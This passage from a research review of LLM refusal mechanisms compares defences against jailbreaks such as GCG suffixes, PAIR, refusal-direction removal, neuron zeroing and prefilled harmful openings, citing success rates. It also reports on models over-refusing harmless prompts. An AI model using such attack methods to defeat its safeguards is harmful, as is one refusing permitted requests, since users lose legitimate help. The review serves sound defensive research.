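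Real refusal is more complicated than a single score, since *HARC* found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. The same attack also shifts some requests much further than others, and real scores need not follow a bell curve. If harmful requests formed a tight cluster well above the threshold even under attack, raising the threshold a little would not make the model answer more of them. The percentages in the tables are therefore not predictions, but real models do show several of the same patterns.

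### Thresholds in real models

Researchers can estimate separation and threshold from two refusal rates. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this with signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z is the inverse of Φ, then

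d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

Here d′ is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, and c is the threshold's position relative to their midpoint. In the invented model, moving the threshold from 1 to 1.5 raises c from −0.5 to 0 and leaves d′ at 3.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The average threshold, c, was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and c was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models. Average d′, which measures how well a model separates the groups, changed little, from 2.25 under one kind of prompt to 2.46 under another, but it differed greatly between models. A system prompt therefore mostly moves the threshold, while d′ seems to depend on how the developer built and trained the model.

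The study used plain requests, so it did not measure the attacker's shift. It also tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each. It counted every reply other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, so d′ was too low for models that answered harmful requests with safe alternatives.

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, which have no obvious connection to refusal. On plain harmful requests, steering typically changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 points. When the researchers also wrapped the requests in a simple text attack, some vectors raised that share by more than 30 points. The threshold model predicts this pattern, since the attack brings more requests close to the boundary.

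Li and colleagues also compared each vector with the refusal direction. In five of their six models, the angle between the two explained at least 85% of the variation in how much a vector helped or hindered one of the attacks. In the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, it explained almost none. Removing the part of a vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the vector's effect on attack success, which is better evidence of cause than the correlation alone.

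Some steering vectors are meant to make a model more compliant, which is similar to what a developer does to reduce over-refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that one such vector raised the success rate of one text attack on Llama-2-7B from 77% to 95%, and of another from 10% to 20%. If the vector had only moved the model's threshold for refusing, both increases would be the same size in standard deviations. They are about 0.9 and 0.4, so either the vector did more than move the threshold or the difference is due to sampling error.

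Where a cut-off is set matters much less when the harmful and ordinary groups are far apart. Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, trained a small classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to estimate the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. When the estimate passes an adjustable cut-off, the system inserts a hidden sentence that redirects the reply. Any cut-off between about 0.2 and 0.8 caught most harmful replies and few ordinary ones. At the default setting, unsafe replies fell from 55.4% to 25.0%, while the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

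This separation probably overstates how well the classifier would work in practice. The ordinary tasks came from IFEval, and they are much easier to tell from harmful requests than harmless prompts that look alarming are. Fonseca and colleagues also simulated the attack by forcing the model to begin its response with agreement, and did not test an attack search that also tries to fool the classifier.

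### Turning refusal up

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to a refusal dial on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Joad and colleagues used to break activations into features, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature and nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Changing a number in the list before the decoder runs turns the corresponding feature up or down.

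The autoencoder for Phi-3 Mini had 24,576 features, with 32 active at a time. To find features involved in refusal, the researchers gave the model one plainly dangerous request and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then fixed each one in turn at a high value and counted refusals on 250 other prompts, and two features had the most noticeable effect on the count.

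The table shows the effect of holding the stronger of the two at a fixed value on every input. The refusal rates come from WildGuard, a test set that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless ones written in a similar style. The d′ values are calculated from those two rates using the formula above.

| Feature value | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
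| Not fixed | 58.3% | 6.0% | 1.76 | 68.8% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 1.56 | 58.6% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 1.28 | 36.0% |

Amplifying the feature mostly moved the threshold, but it also made the model somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was closer to a pure threshold shift. Amplifying one of its refusal features raised the refusal rate from 59.8% to 80.0% for harmful requests and from 3.1% to 11.9% for harmless ones, so d′ fell only from 2.12 to 2.02.

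The results against GCG look much better. O'Brien and colleagues fixed both of Phi-3 Mini's refusal features at lower values and tried GCG suffixes on HarmBench requests. The attack success rate fell from 53.75% to 13.0%, 8.0% and 3.25% as the value rose from 4 to 6, while the MMLU score fell only to 65.8%, 64.2% and 61.7%. This defence would sacrifice little general capability if it worked as well against suffixes optimised on the amplified model, but the researchers reused suffixes found on the model without amplification. They also give no over-refusal rate for these settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much the added resistance increased refusals of harmless requests.

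A test with PAIR, which rewrites its prompts to adapt to the amplified model, suggests that the old suffixes matter. With the stronger feature fixed at 6, PAIR's success rate fell only from 91.4% to 82.0%. The comparison is loose because this test amplified one feature instead of two and covered just five harmful topics. Lowering the success rate to about 10% required fixing the feature at 12, where the model refused most harmless requests and its MMLU score nearly halved.

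The researchers found no refusals among the model's answers to the ability tests. The model got more questions wrong, and its MMLU score fell as it chose option C far too often. Amplifying a feature linked to Western philosophy could lower the scores even more. The loss of ability therefore seems to come from forcing any feature to an unnatural value, and is weak evidence about whether refusal itself conflicts with ability.

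Much of the damage also went away when the researchers amplified the feature only for prompts that a separate classifier had flagged as unsafe. Refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts then rose by 27.6 points, compared with 37.7 when the feature was always on. In the threshold model, the classifier adds separation. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives attackers another component to fool.

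### The refusal-escape theorem

These experiments leave open whether some trade-off is unavoidable. A theorem in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, May 2026) comes closest to an argument that it is. The paper starts from the idea that a perfectly safe model would base its refusals only on how harmful a request is, so changing the input without changing the perceived harm would not affect whether the model refuses.

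They treat the input X as a point in the space of embeddings, as an embedding attack does. Let g(X) be the gradient of a signal that rises as the model moves from refusing to answering. Let U(X) be the set of directions in which a small change of input alters how harmful the model takes the request to be. The refusal-escape direction is the part of the gradient left over after projecting out U(X):

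e(X) = g(X) − (the part of g(X) that lies in U(X))

Suppose, for example, that an input has just two coordinates and only the first affects perceived harm. If g = (−3, 1), then e = (0, 1). An attacker can weaken the refusal by increasing the second coordinate, and the model will still understand the request as harmful. If g = (−3, 0), then e = 0, and a small change can weaken the refusal only by making the request seem less harmful. (The paper allows for several signals at once, which gives a set of escape directions instead of one.)

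The theorem is about making e(X) exactly zero for every input in some region of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues first show that e(X) is a sum of contributions from the steps that rescale activations, the way each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a mismatch at the end of the network between perceived harm and the decision to refuse. The attention and feed-forward layers, which do most of the model's computing, have to cancel these contributions because training cannot simply set each one to zero. These layers also have to produce useful answers to harmless requests.

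Let A(X) be the total correction that these layers supply at input X. Removing the escape directions requires A to equal a particular function A_h throughout the harmful region. Good behaviour on harmless requests requires A to equal a function A_b throughout a harmless region. By the theorem, no single setting of the weights can meet both requirements if A_h and A_b are different functions.

Two regions that do not overlap would normally allow two different functions. The conflict comes from the assumption that all of these functions are analytic, which means that near every point each one equals a power series, such as a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …. An analytic function is extremely rigid. If it is zero on any small patch of a connected region, however tiny, it is zero on the whole region. The proof uses this rule twice:

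1. Suppose one setting of the weights meets both requirements. Then A − A_h is zero throughout the harmful region, so it is zero everywhere, including the harmless region.
2. In the harmless region, A therefore equals A_h. It also equals A_b there, by the second requirement.
3. So A_h − A_b is zero on the harmless region, and by the same rule it is zero everywhere. But then A_h and A_b are the same function, which contradicts the starting condition.

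The proof is correct but depends on the word "exactly". Consider the function 1/(1 + e^(−10x)). It is analytic, so it cannot be exactly 0 on one stretch of the line and exactly 1 on another. Yet it stays below 0.0001 wherever x is less than −1 and above 0.9999 wherever x is greater than 1. An analytic function can come arbitrarily close to different constants on two separate stretches. Similarly, a network's escape directions might be tiny near harmful requests while the network still behaves almost perfectly on harmless ones. Chen and colleagues agree that reducing the directions below some threshold may be enough in practice, and they leave open what would be lost by doing so.

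The result also depends on A_h and A_b being different. Chen and colleagues argue that they generally will be, but do not prove it for any particular model. The second requirement is also stricter than a developer needs, because it specifies one exact function on harmless inputs when many slightly different functions would give good answers.

Analyticity is a fair assumption for networks built from smooth operations. A mixture-of-experts model sends different inputs through different sub-networks, and the assumption fails at the boundaries between these routes. Chen and colleagues note that the argument applies to such a model only within a region where the routing stays the same. If a harmful request and a harmless one take different routes, the theorem does not connect them.

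The paper's experiments show how its theory describes known attacks, but they don't measure what a model must give up to resist them. Chen and colleagues took successful attacks of five kinds on five open models and traced a straight path from each harmful prompt to its attacked version. Almost all of the movement from refusal to answering along these paths was in the escape direction. But measuring this required a stand-in for U(X), and they used the gradient at the original prompt, with zeros at the positions where the attack would add tokens. With this choice, the whole effect of an attack that only adds tokens, such as GCG, counts as escape by definition.

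In the threshold model, exact removal would mean that an attacker who leaves the perceived harm unchanged has a shift of 0. Even if that is impossible, cutting the shift from 2 to 1 lowers attack success from 69% to 31% at the higher threshold. The theorem does not rule out such a reduction or establish what it would require.

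## Training against white-box attacks and its cost in response rate

The refusal-escape theorem doesn't rule out reducing what an attacker gains from a white-box search, even if developers can't eliminate it. Hardening is further training meant to make refusals hold under such attacks. Most hardening methods make GCG much less successful, but they usually also make the model refuse more harmless requests. The increase ranges from almost nothing to most of a test set.

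### Whether ordinary preference training is enough

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) found a large difference in resistance between kinds of refusal training across 13 open models. Six of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had safety training with human feedback or DPO. Any refusals by the other seven came from supervised fine-tuning. GCG needed fewer steps on these seven and got harmful answers from them more often. On Llama-2-13B, suffixes optimised on the model itself raised the share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues concluded that preference-trained models are extremely hard to break with optimised suffixes.

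Later results don't support such a strong conclusion. Coalson and Hong used GCG to get harmful answers from Llama-2-7B, one of the six preference-trained models, on 58% of requests. The earlier test was less demanding. Meade and colleagues searched for one suffix that would work on 25 requests, while Coalson and Hong used the HarmBench version of GCG, which searches for a new suffix for each request. The earlier study also stopped each reply after 64 tokens. Its judge, Llama Guard, tends to miss harmful replies, while the HarmBench classifier used in the later study tends to overcount them.

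Preference-trained models may still be more resistant than fine-tuned ones, since all 13 were given the same test. But the two groups also differ in ways other than training method. For example, several of the preference-trained models had been through extensive red-teaming.

### What each method trains against

Most hardening methods interfere with the model while it processes a harmful request and train it to refuse anyway. In simplified form, they minimise

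L = −log P*(refusal | harmful request) + λ × (change in replies to harmless requests)

Here P* is the probability the model assigns to a refusal during the interference, and λ sets how much the harmless examples count. The methods differ mainly in the interference they use.

| Method | Interference on harmful requests | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | The reply already has a harmful opening | A refusal from that point on |
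| CAT | Optimised changes to the embeddings | A refusal |
| LAT | Optimised changes to the activations | A refusal |
| ReFAT, DeepRefusal | Removal of one refusal direction | A refusal |
| Fail-closed alignment | Removal of every refusal direction found so far | A refusal that uses some other mechanism |
| Circuit breakers | None | Internal states unlike the original ones |

Recovery training targets the weakness that GCG's objective exploits, a model's tendency to keep complying once it has started. Each training example consists of a harmful request, the first words of a harmful answer, and a refusal. The loss is the negative log probability of the refusal given everything before it.

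CAT (continuous adversarial training) and LAT (latent adversarial training) include an attack in every training step. If x is the embedded request and δ a change to it, CAT first searches for

δ* = the δ, within a set size, that makes a harmful answer most likely

and then adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely given x + δ*. LAT does the same with changes to the activations inside the network. The search is expensive. Each update of the weights takes about 11 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with one for recovery training.

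Using real GCG suffixes instead would take far longer, and the resulting defence might not work well against other attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B to withstand GCG, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in AlphaSteer, a defence that pushes a model's activations towards refusal while the model runs. After training on GCG examples only, AlphaSteer had an average harmfulness score of 8.8% under GCG but 32.3% across five other attacks. Their defence learns from simulated activations instead of known attacks, and it mostly kept attack success rates below 5%. Both defences adjust activations while the model runs, so someone who has the weights can leave the adjustment out.

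ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to refuse even when its refusal direction is projected out. DeepRefusal projects it out at randomly chosen layers and positions, and also trains on replies with harmful openings.

Circuit breakers do not train the model to refuse. The model processes harmful requests together with harmful answers, and training changes the activations h that these produce. As Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, write it, the loss has two parts:

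L_erase = average of max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) over harmful examples

L_retain = average distance between h_new and h_old over examples to preserve

Here cos is cosine similarity, so erasing a harmful state means turning it until it is at right angles to the original. The model then often writes gibberish.

### Removing every direction found so far

A model that DeepRefusal has hardened can refuse without its original refusal direction, but it may now depend on another direction that an attacker can find. The fail-closed method of Coalson and Hong repeats the search and the training to prevent this:

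1. A gradient search, of the kind that Wollschläger and colleagues developed, finds a direction that makes the current model refuse when added and answer when removed.
2. The direction joins a list, and a projection removes everything that lies along any combination of the listed directions.
3. The model trains to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts with the projection switched on at every layer and position. It also trains to keep its original behaviour on 4,700 harmless prompts with the projection off.
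4. The process starts again on the retrained model, for ten rounds in all.

The projection is

h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are vectors of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span the listed directions. Suppose that h = (3, 4, 12) and that the search has found r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and then r₂ = (1, 1, 0). Removing only r₂ gives (−0.5, 0.5, 12), which still has a component along r₁, so the model could go on using r₁ to refuse. Removing everything that r₁ and r₂ span gives (0, 0, 12), and refusal has to come from the third coordinate.

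On harmless prompts, the loss measures how much the retrained model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's. It sums the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, over the tokens of the reply. The training replies come from the model being trained, and a filter discards harmful answers and wrong refusals. When Coalson and Hong used ready-made replies instead, mostly from another model, attacks succeeded almost twice as often and the response rate fell slightly.

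To check that the refusal mechanisms are independent, the ten directions found during training were removed from the finished Llama-3-8B, one after another. Harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. In a variant trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, the same test raised harmful answers from 0% to 97%. That variant had also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but they depended on one another.

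An attacker could also try directions other than those ten. When Coalson and Hong ran a gradient search for a refusal direction and removed the one it found, the hardened Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 17% of requests, compared with 93% for the undefended version. The hardened model therefore does not have complete backup for every direction.

### Five models under GCG

Coalson and Hong also provide the most useful comparison of resistance with response rate. They took five undefended models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and hardened each in five ways. They ran GCG separately against every version, so no result depends on suffixes generated for another model. They used 200 harmful requests, or 100 for the largest model, and measured over-refusal on 50 harmless XSTest prompts. The comparison omits circuit breakers and also ReFAT, whose published results they could not reliably reproduce.

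The table below shows results averaged over the five models. The last column gives the drop in response rate for each point by which hardening lowered GCG's success rate.

| Training | GCG success | XSTest response rate | Response points lost per point of GCG success removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 92.4% | – |
| Recovery training | 17.3% | 58.8% | 1.2 |
| CAT | 6.0% | 46.4% | 1.2 |
| LAT | 2.0% | 61.2% | 0.7 |
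| DeepRefusal | 6.3% | 59.6% | 0.9 |
| Fail-closed | 1.7% | 79.6% | 0.3 |

Four of the five methods lowered the response rate by more than 30 points. Fail-closed training lowered it by 12.8 points and had the lowest GCG success rate, so these models could reach this level of resistance to standard GCG with a loss well below 30 points.

The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell below gives GCG success first and the XSTest response rate second, both in percent.

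| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 / 72 | 17.5 / 98 | 59.5 / 98 | 40.0 / 100 | 46.0 / 94 |
| Recovery training | 3.5 / 30 | 8.5 / 26 | 8.0 / 40 | 23.5 / 100 | 43.0 / 98 |
| CAT | 19.5 / 20 | 1.0 / 18 | 2.0 / 64 | 6.5 / 72 | 1.0 / 58 |
| LAT | 1.0 / 10 | 4.5 / 60 | 3.5 / 76 | 1.0 / 74 | 0.0 / 86 |
| DeepRefusal | 5.5 / 60 | 2.5 / 70 | 1.5 / 34 | 11.0 / 62 | 11.0 / 72 |
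| Fail-closed | 1.5 / 46 | 1.0 / 92 | 3.0 / 88 | 1.0 / 76 | 2.0 / 96 |

No model behaved like the average for recovery training. Three became resistant but refused most of the harmless prompts, while Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B kept answering nearly all of them and stayed much more vulnerable. On Qwen, recovery training cut PAIR's success rate from 27% to 10% and stopped three other attacks, but barely changed GCG's success rate. A developer who tested that model only with text attacks would have thought it was well defended with no loss in response rate.

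The fail-closed results also vary by model. Llama 3 answered three fewer of the 50 prompts and Qwen answered one more, while Gemma-2-9B answered 12 fewer and Llama 2 answered 13 fewer. Llama 2 already refused so many harmless prompts that Coalson and Hong used Llama 3's answers for the XSTest examples in its training, to avoid reinforcing those refusals. Its response rate still fell from 72% to 46%.

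LAT is the closest competitor to fail-closed training. Averaged over all six attacks in the study, the attack success rate was 2.1% against LAT and 1.6% against fail-closed training, a difference that could be chance. The case for fail-closed training over LAT therefore rests on response rate. Across all five models, the fail-closed versions answered 199 of 250 harmless prompts and the LAT versions answered 153, a gap of 18 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 26. This interval treats the 250 results as independent, although the models were presumably all given the same 50 prompts. Most of the gap comes from the two Llama models, while the two versions of Gemma-2-9B differ by only one prompt.

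Llama 2 shows that a model can refuse more requests and still be easier to attack. Before any hardening, it refused 28% of the harmless prompts, by far the most of the five models, and GCG succeeded against it 58% of the time. Llama 3 refused 2%, and GCG succeeded 17.5% of the time. After CAT, Llama 2 refused 80% of the harmless prompts, yet PAIR's success rate against it rose from 11% to 31%.

Across the 25 hardened versions, response rate correlates only weakly with GCG success. The correlation calculated from the results is 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. Without the two models that recovery training barely changed, it is −0.28, so the versions that answered more requests were, if anything, slightly more resistant. Differences between the models and methods affect both correlations, and neither shows what would happen if a developer raised one model's response rate.

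### How far to trust the comparison

Fifty harmless prompts give only a rough estimate of the response rate, so small differences between methods on a single model mean little. Coalson and Hong also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so an evasive or garbled reply could count as one.

The test also favours fail-closed training, which used the other 200 harmless XSTest prompts as training examples. Those prompts came from the same writers and covered the same ten categories as the test prompts. This is unlikely to explain the method's whole lead, because DeepRefusal also trains on XSTest prompts, according to Dashtbani and Dmitrienko. A test set that none of the methods had used, such as FalseReject, would give a fairer comparison.

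The paper's headline response rate for fail-closed models is 88.5%, higher than the 79.6% in the table above, because it averages the XSTest result with the response rate on 1,000 much easier everyday prompts from a set called Alpaca. Every hardened model answered at least 85% of the Alpaca prompts, and every fail-closed model answered at least 96%. Undefended models average 95.4% across the two sets, so fail-closed training appears to lower the response rate by 6.9 points. The drop is almost twice as large on XSTest alone, where the prompts look alarming.

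Coalson and Hong ran GCG with its default settings. They ran a new search for each model but did not redesign the attack to suppress several refusal directions at once, so it was not adaptive. Circuit breakers had also resisted standard GCG well before stronger attacks broke them. Coalson and Hong did try another attack, which makes random changes to a request's spelling until one works. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, it succeeded against the fail-closed Llama 2 on 14% of requests, down from 98% without hardening. On Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 82% to 12%, and DeepRefusal did slightly better, at 8%.

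Someone with the weights can also write the opening of the reply and let the model continue. Coalson and Hong treat this attack as outside their main threat model because a chatbot user usually can't do it, but it is easy for anyone running an open model. Fail-closed training reduced the attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. For Llama 3, though, the rate after hardening was between 83.5% and 87.5%, depending on the length of the opening. The same hardened model gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests under GCG, which is designed to make the model produce such an opening itself. Apparently the hardening makes this model much less likely to start complying but does little to stop it once it has started.

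Removing a refusal direction gives another different ranking. The results for Llama-3-8B, in percent, show how much the choice of white-box attack matters. An "averaged direction" is the kind Arditi and colleagues used, and a "searched direction" is one found with gradients.

| Training | GCG success | Averaged direction removed | Searched direction removed | XSTest response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
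| None | 17.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 98 |
| Recovery training | 8.5 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 26 |
| CAT | 1.0 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 18 |
| LAT | 4.5 | 51.5 | 23.5 | 60 |
| DeepRefusal | 2.5 | 16.0 | 37.5 | 70 |
| Fail-closed | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 92 |

LAT appears to resist GCG well, but the simplest direct intervention removes half its refusals. DeepRefusal was trained against removal of the averaged direction, but a direction found by search does more than twice as much damage to it. CAT equals or beats fail-closed training on all three attacks, but it refuses 41 of the 50 harmless prompts.

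Part of the drop in response rate may come from changing too much of the model. Coalson and Hong hardened Gemma-2-9B a second time with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here equal to about 5% of the total. Attack success stayed about the same, and the combined response rate on XSTest and Alpaca rose from 86.1% to 94.4%. The model must have answered at least 90% of XSTest prompts, even if it answered every Alpaca prompt, compared with 76% after full training. Qwen2.5-14B, whose response rate didn't fall, was also hardened with LoRA.

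With fail-closed training, the XSTest response rate of Granite-4.1-8B, the newest model in the study, rose from 94% to 100%, while GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 10%. With DeepRefusal, GCG succeeded 4% of the time, but the model answered only 38% of the harmless prompts. GCG was tested on just 50 requests, so 10% and 4% are five successes and two, and the two methods differ clearly only in response rate.

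The fail-closed loss also weights harmless examples by λ, and the value of λ affects both attack success and response rate. But the LoRA result suggests that a developer can recover some answers to harmless requests without changing λ.

### Separating harmful from borderline requests

Hardening can raise over-refusal because a harmless request with alarming wording produces activations close to those of harmful ones. Training that disrupts the harmful states then disrupts the harmless ones too. X-Boundary, the method of Lu and colleagues, adds a third term to the circuit-breaker loss to push them apart:

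L_separate = average of max(0, cos(h_new(refused harmful request), h_old(borderline harmless request)))

The term is zero once the model's states when refusing a harmful request are at right angles to its states when answering a borderline one. In the threshold model, this is meant to improve separation instead of moving the threshold.

Lu and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning, DPO and circuit breakers, all adapted to attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The table gives the success rate of one such attack, ActorAttack, and the share of harmless prompts that each version refused.

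| Training | Llama-3-8B: attack success | XSTest refused | PHTest refused | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | XSTest refused | PHTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 6.8% | 13.7% | 76.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 19.5% | 27.2% | 57.3% | 21.0% | 46.0% | 53.7% |
| DPO | 17.5% | 20.0% | 41.0% | 38.0% | 21.6% | 32.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 23.6% | 52.0% | 15.5% | 20.6% | 43.7% |
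| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.4% | 28.7% | 17.5% | 10.4% | 15.0% |

X-Boundary resists this attack about as well as circuit breakers and refuses far fewer harmless prompts. It still doubles Llama 3's refusals on PHTest, an increase that barely shows up on XSTest. On OR-Bench, X-Boundary brought Llama 3 back to its original 8% refusal rate, but that result is less informative because X-Boundary's borderline training prompts also came from OR-Bench.

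Lu and colleagues also added the training components one at a time. Qwen trained with circuit breakers on only single-turn requests refused 14.7% of PHTest prompts, and ActorAttack succeeded against it 63% of the time. Adding multi-turn examples cut the attack's success to 15.5% but raised PHTest refusals to 43.7%. Borderline harmless examples brought refusals down to 25%, and the separation term brought them down to 15%, while the attack's success rose by only 2 percentage points. When they used more borderline examples (500) instead of the separation term, training hardly reduced the attack's success.

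These results also help explain why estimates of how much circuit breakers increase over-refusal disagree. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured 4% on XSTest for a Llama-3-8B model with circuit breakers, far below the 23.6% in the table. When Lu and colleagues left out the multi-turn examples, they measured 12%. The rest of the gap may arise because the model that scored 4% had memorised some XSTest prompts, all of which are in the original circuit-breaker training data, according to Dashtbani and Dmitrienko.

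None of this establishes that X-Boundary resists white-box attacks, because all three attacks in the main comparison work through conversation alone. ActorAttack used prepared questions, another used fixed templates, and the third adjusted its questions to the model's replies but was not designed to defeat X-Boundary. X-Boundary may be vulnerable to white-box attacks because it erases harmful states with the same loss as circuit breakers, which Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack defeated on every request.

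### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Someone with the weights can also look for the neurons that matter most for refusal and set them to zero. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes between reading an activation and updating it. In many models, most refusals depend on a few thousand neurons, and zeroing them leaves general ability largely intact. Two methods from 2026 train the model to refuse without those neurons.

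Distributed safety alignment, or DSA, comes from Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*. It first estimates how much the loss on a refusal would rise if a neuron fell silent. For a neuron with activation a, the score is the average of

max(0, −a × slope of the refusal loss with respect to a)

If a is 2 and the slope is −0.3, setting the neuron to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6, so the neuron supports refusal. If the slope is +0.3, removing the neuron should make refusal more likely, so the score is 0. DSA switches off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training, along with a random 15% of the rest at each step. Without the random part, refusal could come to depend on another small group of neurons that an attacker would then find. With these neurons off, the model trains both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones. DSA switches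 all the neurons back on after training.

ABS-Align, the method of Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, identifies neurons by comparing activations on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording. It switches off the most important neurons first, then switches off more as training goes on, using DPO to restore refusal each time. On Gemma-2-2B, this gradual schedule led to an average harmfulness score of 0.23 under attack, compared with 0.38 when all the neurons were switched off at the start.

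Both papers report little or no increase in over-refusal. The table gives values before and after hardening. The attack results for DSA are the share of requests that got harmful answers, while those for ABS-Align are average harmfulness scores from 0 to 1, so the two aren't directly comparable.

| Method and model | XSTest prompts refused | Neurons removed | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
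| DSA, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% → 4.8% | 0.89 → 0.03 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| DSA, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% → 3.6% | 0.56 → 0.02 | 0.42 → 0.05 |
| ABS-Align, Gemma-2-2B | 2% → 4% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| ABS-Align, Llama-3-8B | 5% → 1% | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| ABS-Align, Llama-3.2-3B | 4% → 4% | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| ABS-Align, Qwen-3-4B | 3% → 1% | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

DSA's over-refusal results are more convincing than ABS-Align's, because the percentages correspond to all 250 harmless XSTest prompts and its listed training data include none of them. On Qwen, DSA's increase is two prompts. ABS-Align was trained on other XSTest prompts, and its test used 100, so changes of two to four prompts could easily be chance.

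Disabling neurons during training seems to improve resistance more than the extra refusal training does. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gave Gemma-2-2B the same DPO training with no neurons disabled, its score under neuron removal was 0.52 instead of 0.23, and it refused seven of the 100 harmless prompts instead of four.

Xie and colleagues likewise found that ordinary preference training gave uneven protection. On Llama-3.2-3B, it cut successful neuron-removal attacks from 176 to 22 of 313 harmful requests, but on Qwen2.5-7B only from 279 to 245. SN-Tune, which tunes safety neurons directly, made Qwen refuse 36.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, and neuron removal still succeeded on 273 of the 313 harmful requests. Like Llama 2 under GCG, the model refused many harmless requests but still resisted the attack poorly.

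A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses almost everything. When DSA switched off 1,000 neurons during training instead of 8,000, neuron removal failed on every harmful request, but the model answered only 32.5% of harmless ones. Xie and colleagues chose 8,000 because the model then answered every harmless request, even though nine attacks succeeded.

Both studies adapted their attacks to some extent. Xie and colleagues searched for the important neurons again on every hardened model. Their main attack removed about 3,700 neurons, fewer than half the number that DSA had switched off in training, so they also repeated the search and removal. By the third round they had removed about 10,200 neurons from Qwen, and the attack succeeded on 39 of the 313 requests, up from nine. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko reran their neuron search on the hardened models with three times as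 many rounds. The average harmfulness score rose from 0.11 to 0.25 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.13 to 0.29 on Qwen-3-4B, still far below the scores of the undefended models. Both adapted attacks are more extensive versions of the attack that each method trained against, and neither study's main tests include GCG.

Resistance to one kind of damage may not protect a model against another. DSA's Qwen model withstood the loss of thousands of neurons, but it still gave harmful answers to 289 of 313 requests when a single refusal direction was removed, compared with 299 under the same attack before hardening. An activation direction can involve many neurons, so spreading refusal over more neurons does not necessarily spread it over more directions.

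## What happens to resistance when over-refusal is reduced

Hardening usually makes a model refuse more harmless requests, so reducing over-refusal might make attacks succeed more often. The ideal experiment would train a hardened model to answer more harmless requests, then run a new adaptive attack on the versions from before and after that training. No study described here does all of that. Two ran GCG, and neither found a large loss of resistance. The others used plain harmful requests, attack prompts written in advance, or replies with the opening already written, and most of them found some loss.

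### FalseReject training under GCG

Zhang and colleagues built FalseReject for both training and testing. The training set has about 15,000 harmless prompts that look alarming, each paired with a reply. Each reply points out a safe and an unsafe reading of the prompt, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and closes with a word of caution.

To measure the effect, the researchers took pretrained models with no safety tuning and trained two versions of each. One version learned from 12,000 general examples from Tulu 3, an open instruction-tuning collection, and the other also learned from 1,300 FalseReject examples. Training on the Tulu examples alone is evidently enough to produce refusals, because every model trained that way gave safe replies to at least 99% of AdvBench requests.

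The table gives percentages for the two models that the researchers attacked with GCG. AutoDAN searches for readable attack prompts by mutation and selection, and its figures are for the more successful of its two versions.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, Tulu only | Qwen2.5-7B, FalseReject added | Llama-3.2-1B, Tulu only | Llama-3.2-1B, FalseReject added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful replies to FalseReject test prompts | 65.5 | 99.2 | 66.4 | 97.1 |
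| Safe replies to SORRY-Bench requests | 91.8 | 94.7 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| GCG success | 51.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 | 46.0 |
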